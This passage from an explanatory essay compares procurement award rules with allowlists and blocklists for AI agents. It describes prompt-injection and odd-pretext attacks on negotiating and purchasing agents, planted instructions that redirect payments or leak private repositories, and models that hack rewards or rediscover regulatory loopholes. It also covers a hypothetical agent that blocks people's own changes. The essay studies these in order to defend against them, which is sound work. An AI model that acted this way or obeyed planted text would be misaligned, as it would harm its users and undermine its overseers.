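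If a contractor bids too low by mistake but has to honor its price, the buyer saves money. A town might get a €1 million road for €846,000. But the town suffers if the contractor demands more money, works slowly, skimps on the work or goes bankrupt. Firms can also bid low deliberately. Decarolis describes models in which some firms lose little by defaulting, so they can gamble on costs turning out low and threaten to abandon the contract if they don't. These firms can offer the lowest prices, so a buyer who looks only at price will tend to choose them.

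### Lowest price or average price in Turin

Decarolis measured this effect using a change in how Turin awarded contracts. From January 2000 to June 2006, national rules required Italian authorities to use an average-bid rule for most public works worth less than about €5 million. Firms offered discounts on a maximum price that engineers had calculated from regional price lists. The authority set aside the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts and averaged the rest. It then averaged the remaining discounts that were above this first average. The highest discount below the second average won. The authority automatically rejected larger discounts as too good to be true, so the winner was always a fairly ordinary offer.

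In January 2003, after a case of collusion among bidders became public, the city of Turin began awarding all its contracts to the lowest reliable bid. The surrounding county did the same two months later. The central government challenged both reforms in court, which kept other authorities from following until the national rules changed in July 2006. Decarolis could therefore compare the changes in Turin with changes over the same period in similar authorities that kept the average-bid rule. The contracts were for simple works, mostly roads, worth between €300,000 and €5 million.

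| Effect of switching to the lowest price | City of Turin | County of Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | Up by 12–14% of the maximum price | Up by about 8% of the maximum price |
| Cost overruns | Up by 4–7% of the maximum price | About a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
| Delay in finishing | Up by 19–39% of the contract period | About a third of the city's increase, not statistically significant |
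| Time from opening the bids to the award | Up by 24–34 days | Up by 35–59 days |

In the city, between a third and a half of the initial saving went back to contractors through cost overruns. Even so, Decarolis estimates that the switch lowered the final cost by about 8% of the maximum price, or €80,000 to €100,000 per contract. This estimate excludes the cost of the delays to road users.

The evidence for lower prices is stronger than the evidence for worse performance. The effect on price held in every check, but the effects on overruns and delays were no longer significant at the 5% level once Decarolis controlled for each authority's trend over time or its efficiency at collecting taxes. The only earlier direct test that Decarolis found also suggests that price auctions worsen performance. In 93 electricity contracts across five US states, they raised the probability of a breach of contract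 by 50% compared with negotiation.

The differences between the city and the county suggest that checking the lowest bid helps limit overruns and delays. Under the new system, an authority's engineers could ask bidders to justify their prices and reject a bid they found unreliable. The county's awards slowed more than the city's, which Decarolis takes as a sign of more thorough checks. Its discounts grew less, perhaps because firms bid less aggressively when they expect a check, and its overruns and delays barely increased. However, the county had a smaller budget for overruns, and roads were one of its few core tasks, so it may have managed its contractors more strictly regardless of the checks. A comparison of two authorities can't separate the effect of the checks from the effect of stricter management.

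Checking was cheap compared with the savings. Two engineers working 58 extra days at €165 a day each would cost about €19,000. Choosing an ordinary bid avoids this expense but wastes much of the benefit of competition, because the most efficient firm has little advantage over the others. *Comparing public procurement auctions* (Decarolis, 2018) puts the minimum loss of efficiency under the average-bid rule at 11% to 41%.

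### Asking the lowest bidder to explain

European Union law requires a similar check. Under Article 69 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a public buyer must ask the bidder to explain any tender (a formal offer) that appears abnormally low for the work, goods or services. The bidder may point to a cheaper production method, unusually favorable conditions, an original solution or government aid, among other reasons. The buyer then assesses the evidence in consultation with the bidder, and may reject the tender only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily account for the price. It must reject the tender if the price is low because the bidder breaks applicable environmental, social or labor laws.

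Under the rule, the buyer asks questions about an unusual price without assuming that the offer is bad. A firm that has found a better way to build a bridge can explain its method and win the contract. The buyer also doesn't have to foresee every way a low price could go wrong and write a separate prohibition for each.

But an honest explanation doesn't make an offer suitable. If a buyer applied the same procedure to the livestreamed hotel room, it would certainly ask about the price of 100 yen, and the manager would mention the camera. The camera fully explains the price, so the buyer could not reject the room for being abnormally cheap. It would need a separate privacy requirement. The buyer would at least learn that this requirement was missing, perhaps in time for the next purchase. If a room with a camera had an ordinary price, the buyer would not ask about it.

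Buyers also have to decide what counts as an abnormally low tender. Megremis writes in *Abnormally Low Tenders* that there is no commonly accepted definition and no framework for detecting such tenders in practice. Buyers must still identify and investigate suspect tenders, a duty the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed, as Geldards' *ECJ hands down judgment on abnormally low tenders* reports. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of the Public Procurement Directives* (2025) says that buyers and other interested parties often struggle to interpret the rule. It also reports that the average number of bids fell from 5.4 in 2006–2010 to 3.4 in 2017–2024, which leaves buyers fewer prices to compare with a suspicious one.

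The Commission's summary gives no figures on how often buyers ask for explanations, how often they then reject the bid, or whether the contracts turn out better. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where authorities disqualified the bid with the largest discount in about 10% of lowest-price auctions because the bidder could not justify the discount. The checks therefore changed who won, but this evidence doesn't show how the rejected firms would have performed.

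In September 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive, as Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* reports. Quality would normally have to count for at least 30% of a bid's score, or 50% for labor-intensive contracts, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. For recurring purchases, buyers could set up a pool of suppliers and invite a random selection when too many come forward for a contract, which would limit how many offers the buyer compares.

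### How approved sellers adapt

Italian suppliers responded differently to each rule for choosing a winner. The 1994 reform originally allowed only lowest-price auctions, and unreliable contractors systematically bid too low. The government first demanded larger deposits from firms that won with very large discounts, and by 1998 it had settled on the average-bid rule. Firms then tried to guess what the others would bid. In Turin, almost all discounts were close to 18%, and groups of firms coordinated their bids. The city abandoned the rule because of a case in which about 95 firms were accused of forming eight cartels.

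After the switch, the average number of bidders per contract in the city fell from 60 to 8, and the average winning discount rose from 17% to 31%. Some of the earlier bidders may have bid only to help a cartel shift the average, which is pointless when the lowest price wins. From 2008 the government required lowest-price awards for all contracts above €1 million, but it reversed this in 2011 after Milan complained of delays and small authorities said they lacked the staff to check bids. Firms needed a certificate under both rules, but certification did not prevent reckless bids or collusion.

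Competition on price can also push every seller to the same extreme. Arthur Cox's *Public Procurement* describes an Italian tender in which several firms offered to cut their own fee by 100%, so the buyer had to draw lots. A fee of zero is at the edge of the permitted set, like the corner diets. Italian law prohibits awarding contracts on price alone for standardized services when labor makes up at least half of the cost.

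Sellers can also adapt in ways that help the buyer. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studied a buyer that had awarded contracts on price alone, then began auditing its suppliers and counting their past performance when they bid for new work. Compliance with safety and quality standards rose from 25% of the audited items to 90%. Every supplier improved, the gains lasted, and the buyer paid almost nothing extra. The quality of the buyer's own output also rose, which suggests that suppliers didn't improve the audited items by neglecting everything else.

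Past performance is harder to fake than a promise in a bid, and suppliers who want more contracts have a reason to perform well. That incentive would be weak for a hotel that expects to see a traveler only once, unless the firm shares its employees' reviews with the assistant that books the next trip.

### When AI agents negotiate

When an AI agent buys or sells, it reads what the other side writes, so an approved seller can try to persuade it with words as well as a better offer. One method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in text it will read. In earlier work on a simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research found that GPT-4o and some smaller models were highly vulnerable to such attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

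In May 2026, Huang, Payne and colleagues described a less familiar kind of attack in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*. They had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many unrelated to trade, and invent about a dozen negotiating strategies from each. The resulting 30,000 strategies relied on strange pretexts that most people would dismiss at once.

The team tested the odd strategies in a market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans and valued each at $4. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 left both better off. They had five turns to reach a deal, and either could walk away. When GPT-5 played both roles without any special strategy, all 1,000 negotiations ended well for both sides. The team then gave the buyer the odd strategies and counted how often the seller accepted less than $4 a bean, which was worse for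 the seller than no deal. This happened in 0.2% of negotiations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the seller, 0.5% with GPT-5, and 17.1% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the strategies worked because they were unlike anything in the models' safety training. The sellers resisted well-known tactics, such as opening with an extreme price or appealing to authority, and sometimes named the tactic in their reasoning. But the published loss rates compare odd strategies only with no strategy, not with familiar tactics, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from oddness. The models tested are also older than today's best.

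A loss rate of 0.5% is still a problem for an agent that trades often. A buyer who opened 1,000 negotiations with GPT-5 sellers could expect the seller to lose money on about five. The rates are also averages over many strategies. If some strategies work repeatedly, a buyer who records the results and reuses the best ones would do much better than the average. The team did not publish success rates for individual strategies, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

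The sellers lost money in these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI agents that buy. But a purchasing agent faces the same kind of pressure, because every seller on its list can write to it. Huang and colleagues cite a case that *The Wall Street Journal* documented outside the laboratory. The newspaper's journalists used invented reasons and fake documents to persuade an AI agent that ran a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss.

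## Is a list of permitted actions safer than a list of forbidden ones?

If Huang and colleagues are right, AI sellers lost money to strange pretexts because their training had covered only familiar tricks. A blocklist has the same weakness, since it stops only what its author thought of. The traditional remedy is an allowlist, which permits only what someone has approved.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for computers that many people share. Under one of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they traced to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, the system refuses every request unless someone has granted permission. One reason is that the designers of a large system will always give some files and programs too little thought, and it is safer if nobody can reach those. Another is that people are more likely to notice a missing permission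 than a missing prohibition. If an administrator forgets to give an accountant access to the payroll, the accountant soon complains, but a visitor whom the administrator forgot to keep out has no reason to, and normal work may never reveal the error.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky reached the same preference by thinking about optimizers. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when someone dislikes the result of a search and forbids it, the best remaining option is often very similar, changed just enough to escape the prohibition.

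The main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points from the score of any plan that does this. The AI then plans to use cocaine. When the programmers penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. When they penalize it for forcing any drug on people, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, then advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping people with their garbage. The problem seems solved until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit and finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

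Heroin scored well because it makes people intensely happy at little cost. The substitutes score well for the same reason, and penalizing heroin doesn't change that. The hotel assistant that ignores distance behaves similarly. Its room 25 kilometers from the meeting left the traveler $75 worse off on balance, or $3 per kilometer. If the firm forbids that hotel, the assistant books another at 24.8 kilometers, and the loss is $74.40. If the firm forbids everything beyond 20 kilometers, the assistant books a room at 20 kilometers, and the loss is $60. The broader rule helps more, but the assistant still books as far away as the rule allows.

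Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem:

- The search must choose options by a criterion that similar options also satisfy, as when an AI picks actions for their consequences.
- There must be too many similar options for anyone to be sure of describing them all. In tic-tac-toe, someone who forbids the center square can check that none of the other eight serves the same purpose.
- People must be unable to define exactly what they value. Chess is too complicated for people to list every winning move, but the rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches.

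Business behavior provides some evidence too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses that care only about the letter of the law often switch to a close variant. Dantzig's program did much the same when it replaced bran with molasses.

Arbital favors conservative categories of actively approved strategies over lists of forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden plans permits every other plan the AI can conceive of, and that set grows as the AI learns.

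In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but saw the problem as an argument against the whole approach of giving an AI an explicit goal to maximize and then patching it. He wrote that such a design "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. In his view, if people can't explicitly define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky replied that he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced AI will maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected that even an AI designed to take actions its overseers approve of would turn out to maximize something in this way, once someone worked out the details.

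Christiano's objection also applies to many allowlists. An assistant that picks the cheapest approved hotel is still maximizing an explicit score, and the list only limits which hotels it can choose.

### How well do patches work?

Developers do now build systems that maximize a score with added penalties, although the score usually comes from a learned model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models with the formula

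reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favor. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a creative-writing task, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the models scored higher on outside benchmarks late in training: 3.84 instead of 3.39 for counseling, and 60.8 instead of 56.0 for creative writing.

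The patches helped, but more were still needed. The counseling run produced 20 penalties in 200 steps. Some habits disappeared, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate, so the list tended to grow. Reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) still occurred after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

Patches might work better if the AI learned the general rule behind them. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. After its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, then a red one. The essay suggests having the robot treat each prohibition as an example and infer that it shouldn't break any vases. A reader objected that the problem is artificial, since a child whose grandfather yells about a white vase doesn't conclude that other things are fine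 to break. The essay's author later wrote that he no longer really agreed with the essay.

Some experimental evidence supports the reader. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers took a language model that had learned to cheat and penalized it by a fixed amount whenever they detected cheating during training. The cheating rate fell below 20%, while performance on the real task kept improving. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on two other sets of programming problems, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. The penalty could cover cheating in general because the researchers could detect it, but the programmers in the happiness example had no test for bad ways of making people happy.

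In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested patches to rules whose purpose was harder to define. They built 72 simulated sets of regulations, including 32 based on real ones from before authorities closed known loopholes. A language model proposed plans and earned rewards for their measured outcomes. After each round, the system added a rule against every loophole the model had exploited, and plans that broke these rules earned nothing. Although nobody told the model to look for loopholes, it rediscovered 61% of the historical ones.

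The added rules often stopped only the most obvious version of an exploit, and the model then found subtler ones. Liu and colleagues found no point at which the rules became stable. However, the reward included a bonus for beating the previous best result, which encouraged the model to keep finding new strategies. Another language model simulated the consequences, so the experiment is better evidence of how patches affect this kind of training than of how real regulations would fare.

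### What does one entry permit?

If whoever writes the list knows every option, either kind of list can produce the same result. For example, permitting 10 of 6,000 hotel offers has the same effect as forbidding the other 5,990. The choice matters when the writer has examined only some of the options.

Suppose 60 of the firm's 6,000 offers are bad, each at a different hotel. The firm has time to examine 600 offers, so it checks three randomly chosen offers out of the 30 at each hotel. On average it finds six of the bad offers. The table shows what it would then permit under three kinds of list.

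| The firm's list | Good offers permitted | Bad offers permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the bad offers it found | 5,940 | 54 |
| Permits only the offers it examined and found good | 594 | 0 |
| Permits every hotel where it found nothing bad | 5,766 | 54 |

The allowlist of hotels permits as many bad offers as the blocklist does, because every approved hotel has 27 offers that nobody examined. The allowlist of exact offers permits none, because the firm has checked every entry. An allowlist can give this assurance only if someone has checked every action it permits, which is possible when the list is finite and names exact actions.

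The exact list may also cost less than it seems to. It excludes nine-tenths of the good offers, but the best remaining offer may be nearly as good as the best overall. If the true values of good offers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $30, and the assistant judges them perfectly, the best of 594 is worth on average about $93 more than a typical good offer. The best of 5,940 is worth about $112 more, so the restriction costs about $19 a booking. It would cost much more if a few offers were far better than the rest. The firm would also have to keep examining offers as hotels changed them.

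Broad entries weaken Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about mistakes. Users complain when an allowlist leaves out something useful, but not when it permits too much. In explaining another of their principles, Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people don't notice unwanted routes of access during normal use, because normal users don't try them. Permitting an AI agent to use a tool also approves a whole category of actions, unless further rules limit the values the agent can pass to the tool.

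### Conservative concepts

Most useful lists need some categories, because nobody can name every acceptable action in advance. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* discusses how to make these categories narrow by looking for a simple rule that fits the approved examples and covers as few other cases as possible.

Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, with nine members, five of which the person hasn't classified. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" has seven members, only three of them unclassified. The most conservative rule, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", has no unclassified members, but it isn't simple and permits nothing new.

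In the "burrito problem", an AI sees five burritos and five other things, and must then make a burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the examples contains poison, the simplest rule that separates the two groups won't involve poison. Someone could patch this by adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a bad example, but the AI might still use ricin, and after an example with ricin it might use radioactive iodine. A narrow rule based on the five good burritos could exclude all these poisons without anyone listing them, because none of the five contains any. The rule has to describe the burritos themselves rather than their appearance, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

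Arbital applies the same idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could build the burrito with tiny machines. In a computer game where the human players it had observed always walked, it would push a box across the room on foot, even if it could fly.

Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts need separate research. Suppose people have a process that can determine, given enough time, whether an object is a good burrito. An AI that learns from the results of this process will get the most reward by making things that are definitely burritos, so it should learn to be careful without a special rule. Christiano felt hopeless about the approach if the AI has to extrapolate from examples without such a process.

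Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof judge that knew about every poison. Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. If it evaluates 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each as the AI used to make it, and evaluation will still take only half as many resources as production. Christiano said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets such a judge win. The over-optimized reward models described earlier show what can happen when the judge is too weak.

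### A list of permitted changes

In June 2018 the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase*, proposed listing permitted changes to the world instead of permitted actions. The agent estimates what each object around it is. Suppose it is 90% sure that an object is a vase, but after it acts, the object looks like shards and it is only 10% sure. The agent then loses reward in proportion to that drop of 80 percentage points, unless the change from vase to shards is on the list. People build the list by showing the agent videos of acceptable changes. A list can permit shards to become a vase without permitting the reverse.

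Turner tested this in 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds, where agents earned rewards for reaching a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. An agent with the allowlist broke none when its perception was reasonably reliable, though it failed to complete as many as 10 worlds when its perception was poorest.

Turner argued that an incomplete list would cause missed opportunities but not unsafe behavior, much as Saltzer and Schroeder had argued about access. But this holds only for changes that the agent's categories can describe. Running a powerful magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. An agent that comes to see a floor as many separate tiles might pry them up without penalty, even if the list doesn't permit a floor to become tiles. An agent might also mistake a very slow change for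 noise. Permitted changes can also be chained. If the list permits a log to become planks and planks to become ash, the agent can turn a log into ash, even if no one foresaw that.

The agent also has a reason to stop people from making unlisted changes, a problem Turner calls "clinginess". The agent might stop people from breaking their own vases, or put everything in protective storage. The researcher Abram Demski considered this the most damning problem, because adding a safeguard to a well-behaved AI should not make it misbehave.

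Changing the period that the penalty covers doesn't solve this. If the penalty applies only to immediate effects, the agent can leave a vase to fall after the task is over. If it applies to long-term effects, the agent might cure a patient's disease and then kill the patient, because a living patient would cause many changes that nobody listed. Turner acknowledged that the method was not a complete solution and that very capable AI would need other safeguards as well.

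Other readers questioned how useful a list of changes could be. One pointed to a related method in which the agent can ask its user about a few unlisted changes, but Turner replied that the method required someone to enumerate all the possible effects first. Another noted that a task such as winning a war unavoidably has many side effects. An AI would need to understand its user's values in detail to choose among them, and if it did, it might not need the list. Turner saw the list as a backup in case the AI misunderstood those values.

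### Strong search within a narrow category

A narrow category can still contain a bad option. Suppose an optimizer may choose any odd number from 3 to 19 and scores each by how many divisors it has. It picks 15, which has four. The approved examples are all primes, which have only two, so the optimizer has picked the number that differs most from them in the scored quality. Narrowing the category to primes prevents this, but if the score were closeness to 10, the optimizer would pick 11, another number that nobody approved individually.

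Conservatism may keep an AI away from the extreme and unimagined options that a wider search would reach. But Arbital concedes that even a simple, conservative category might contain dangerous instances that a strong enough search would find. Adversarial examples show that this can happen in practice, since the search found misclassified images even though every permitted image was almost identical to a correctly labeled photograph.

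Arbital suggests two repairs. One is for the AI to flag the unusual steps in its plan and ask a user to check them before it acts. This would work for the livestreamed room if the assistant pointed out the camera. But a strong search may produce so many flags that users stop reading them carefully. For example, if the firm flags every kind of booking that made up less than 1 in 1,000 past bookings, it will have to check every pick that scores 10 bits or more against those bookings. More seriously, the check misses any dangerous option that the definition counts as ordinary, which Arbital concedes can happen.

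Flags are more useful if the search doesn't try to avoid them. A planner that loses points for each flag can score better by finding dangerous plans that don't trigger any. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a post reproducing design principles from Yudkowsky's fiction, therefore recommends separating the part of an AI that asks safety questions from the part that finds solutions, and using the answers only to set off warnings. This separation is hard to maintain if people forbid every flagged plan and rerun the search, because their rejections then form a blocklist.

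The other repair is to treat an option as unusual if it is the only ordinary-looking member of the category with a special property that the search selects for. This would catch 15, the only odd number from 3 to 19 with four divisors. But whenever a search has a single winner, that winner is the only option with the highest score, so the rule, taken literally, would always flag it. Similarly, Arbital notes that any event an AI plans is special because the AI planned it. A usable rule would have to specify which properties matter, and its author would have to think of them in advance.

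Choosing the most ordinary option isn't a safe alternative. Under the same fictional principles, an optimizer should choose an unsurprising solution but avoid the least surprising one, because that is also an extreme. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

### How each kind of list fails

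The two kinds of list differ most clearly in how they treat new options. A blocklist permits a new hotel offer until someone forbids it, while an allowlist of individual offers refuses it until someone approves it. If 100 new offers appear and one is bad, the blocklist lets in all 100, including the bad one, and the allowlist keeps out all 100, including the 99 good ones, until the firm examines them. An allowlist of hotels refuses offers from new hotels but accepts new offers from approved hotels, which is how the livestreamed room could get in.

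The longer an AI refuses new options, the more people lose. Turner worried that an AI with a fixed list could leave people stuck with a tolerable future when a better one was possible. The AI could propose additions, but people might approve a bad one. Turner thought the AI should be indifferent to whether people approve its proposals, so that it has no reason to manipulate them.

Neither kind of list corrects a wrong score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a flawed reward, which generally needs replacing, from an environment with missing constraints, which need to be added, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. An assistant that ignores distance will book the farthest permitted room under either kind of list. But with an exact allowlist, the firm has already judged even the worst permitted room acceptable, so it knows how bad the result can be. A blocklist that leaves unexamined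 options open provides no such limit.

A broad prohibition may block good options along with bad ones, while a broad permission lets in bad options along with good ones. In the happiness example, the programmers had to word their ban on forced drug use carefully to avoid shutting down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. In computer security, intruders have long misused programs that administrators had approved. A firm can combine the two lists by approving 200 hotels and forbidding any room with a recording device. The prohibition would exclude the livestreamed room, as well as a cheaper room with a hidden microphone if the hotel disclosed the microphone.

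## What does an AI agent's tool list leave open?

An AI agent's permissions usually combine an allowlist with a blocklist. The allowlist names the agent's tools, which are functions it can run, such as reading a file or sending an email. To use a tool, the agent makes a tool call, made up of the tool's name and arguments (the values passed to it). The arguments for an email call, for example, include the recipient and the message. As with the approved hotels, approving a tool also approves calls that nobody has looked at.

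### How the software decides

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, publish the full decision procedure of one system, a program that stands between a language model and the user's computer. The developer first chooses which tools the model can see. When the model proposes a call, the program allows it, asks the user or refuses. It goes through the following steps and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

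1. Refuse the call if a built-in safety check classes it as unsafe.
2. Refuse it if the agent is in read-only mode and the tool can change something.
3. Refuse it if it matches a prohibition set for the current run.
4. Apply the first matching rule, if any, among those written by the user or the surrounding application.
5. Apply the first matching rule, if any, of the current mode. The mode for working on a single project, for example, allows ordinary file edits and refuses destructive commands.
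6. If no rule matches, ask the user if the tool's settings require confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

The rules can refer to a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so the program can treat two calls to the same tool differently, but only if someone has written a rule that distinguishes them.

The order of the steps also matters. If a user's own rule allows every command, the program stops at step 4 and never reaches the project mode's rule against destructive commands, so only the first three steps can block them. Step 6 also departs from the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The program refuses calls to unknown tools, but it allows a call to a known tool that matches no rule, unless the tool requires confirmation.

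### One tool, many calls

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool, send_money(recipient, amount). If an allowlist approves send_money without restricting its arguments, the agent may pay any amount to anyone. With only 50 possible recipients and whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $1,000, this one entry permits 50,000 different payments.

In their example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. Text planted by an attacker then leads the agent to propose paying $100 to someone else. Both calls use the same tool and amount, so the only way to tell them apart is to check the recipient.

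A tool that runs typed commands on a computer is broader still, because its argument can be almost any program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, a coding agent, had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking them first. Some of these rules allow every command. Others allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same in practice. Someone who allows Python is probably thinking of a few ordinary scripts.

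Developers seem to write few enforceable limits for agents. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public code repositories. Fewer than 1% declared limits on permissions, compared with 33% of files that control automated GitHub workflows. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because it rests on 31 confirmed cases and a fragile method of detecting them.

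Many developers instead write security rules into the model's instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which 84% to 96% of such rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. The model may still follow a rule that has no matching control, but nothing stops a tool call that breaks it.

### Harmless steps in a harmful order

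Suppose the hotel assistant has 12 tools and a task takes six calls. If it can use the same tool more than once, there are 12⁶, or 2,985,984, possible sequences of tools. Reading them all at one per second, without a break, would take about 35 days. If each tool also had ten possible sets of arguments, there would be about 3 trillion sequences.

Reviewing each of the 12 tools separately can miss dangers that come from combining them. Suppose one tool reads employees' passport details and another sends email outside the firm. The assistant needs both, and neither does harm by itself. Of the 2,985,984 orders, 248,117 (8.3%) use the passport tool at some point before the email tool. Most of these are probably harmless, since the email may only confirm a booking. A reviewer can't tell from the order of the tools whether the email contains a passport number.

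Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a real version of this problem. A coding assistant connected to GitHub with one common type of access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The paper cites a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Reading public text, reading private code and publishing are all normal for a coding assistant, but being able to do all three in one session is dangerous.

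Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose a finance agent can read salaries and write to a shared folder, while a press agent can read that folder and email journalists. Neither agent could send salaries to journalists by itself, so reviewing each agent's permissions separately might reveal nothing wrong. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds the case of an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access.

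Parisel proposes drawing a map of such connections. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that their actions are far enough apart in the organization. The distance between two actions on different resources is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. With F at 1, the distance is 1/2 for resources that have only the whole company in common and 1/8 for resources in the same department. The company decides how large a distance justifies an arrow. An agent's effective reach then includes the actions of every agent it can reach by following arrows. The map is deliberately pessimistic, since an arrow shows that influence is possible and not that any data has moved.

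Combinations also make a list hard to edit, because widening one permission can block a legitimate sequence of actions and allow a forbidden one. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete two files, A and B, once each. Its list contains a permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A, and each deletion uses up the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file and the agent then deletes A, that deletion uses up the widened permission and leaves only the one for A. The agent can then delete A again but can't delete B.

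Their system checks whether a change to a list keeps every legitimate sequence working. In a test on 51 purpose-written changes, it approved all 21 that kept every sequence working and none of the 30 that broke at least one. A change that passes this check may still be unsafe. For example, raising the number of permitted emails from one to two breaks no legitimate sequence, but it lets the agent send a report twice.

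### Limiting arguments to what the task needs

The traditional remedy for excess access is least privilege, the rule that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. ToolFence applies it to each request. Before the agent starts work, a separate language model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, but no outside text that an attacker could have written. It then writes a permission for each call it expects the task to need. For every argument, the permission does one of three things:

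- It fixes the value to one in the user's request or a trusted record.
- It requires the value to come from the output of a particular tool.
- It leaves the value free, if the argument is not sensitive.

Each permission to change something can also be used only a limited number of times. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, checks every proposed call against these permissions. For the bill, this reduces the permitted payments from 50,000 to one payment of $100 to BillPay. If the agent proposes a step that no permission covers, another model reviews it and can add a permission.

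Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on simulated tasks in which attackers planted instructions in material the agent would read. The table gives some results for an agent based on the model Qwen3-max. AgentDojo and AgentLAB are collections of such tasks, and AgentLAB's attacks unfold over many steps. CaMeL is an earlier system that tracks where data came from.

| Defense | AgentDojo tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, AgentLAB |
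|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| Restricting which tools are available | 48.3% | 1.5% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Restricting the available tools stopped most attacks on AgentDojo, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by 18 percentage points. The restriction also worked noticeably less well on attacks that use a tool the task needs and change its arguments. These make up only 85 of the 609 attack cases, so they have little effect on the overall attack rate.

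Another experiment removed parts of ToolFence one at a time, using a different model and a different collection of attacks. With no defense, 45.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.1% under the full system. Without the checks on arguments, 24.0% succeeded, while the share of tasks completed under attack hardly changed. Without the reviewer that adds missing permissions, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with the full system, but completed tasks fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, because a list fixed at the start of a task blocked a good deal of legitimate work.

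Li and colleagues also measured wrong refusals directly and found none among 227 legitimate calls. In the same test, checking only the tool's name stopped 31 of 285 unauthorized calls, and the full set of checks stopped 280. The other five all came from one task, in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number. These proportions don't predict performance against real attacks, because the team had added many calls that came at the wrong stage of a task or repeated a permitted action. On AgentLAB, nearly three attacks in ten still succeeded, partly because the reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad.

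These limits are designed for an agent that an attacker has misled. They do less when the agent's search finds an unusual option on its own. If an employee asks for the cheapest room in Fukuoka without naming a hotel, the permission has to accept offers that the search tool returns. The livestreamed room is one of them, so booking it satisfies the rule. To exclude it, the rule would also have to limit the conditions of the stay.

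### Labels that follow the data

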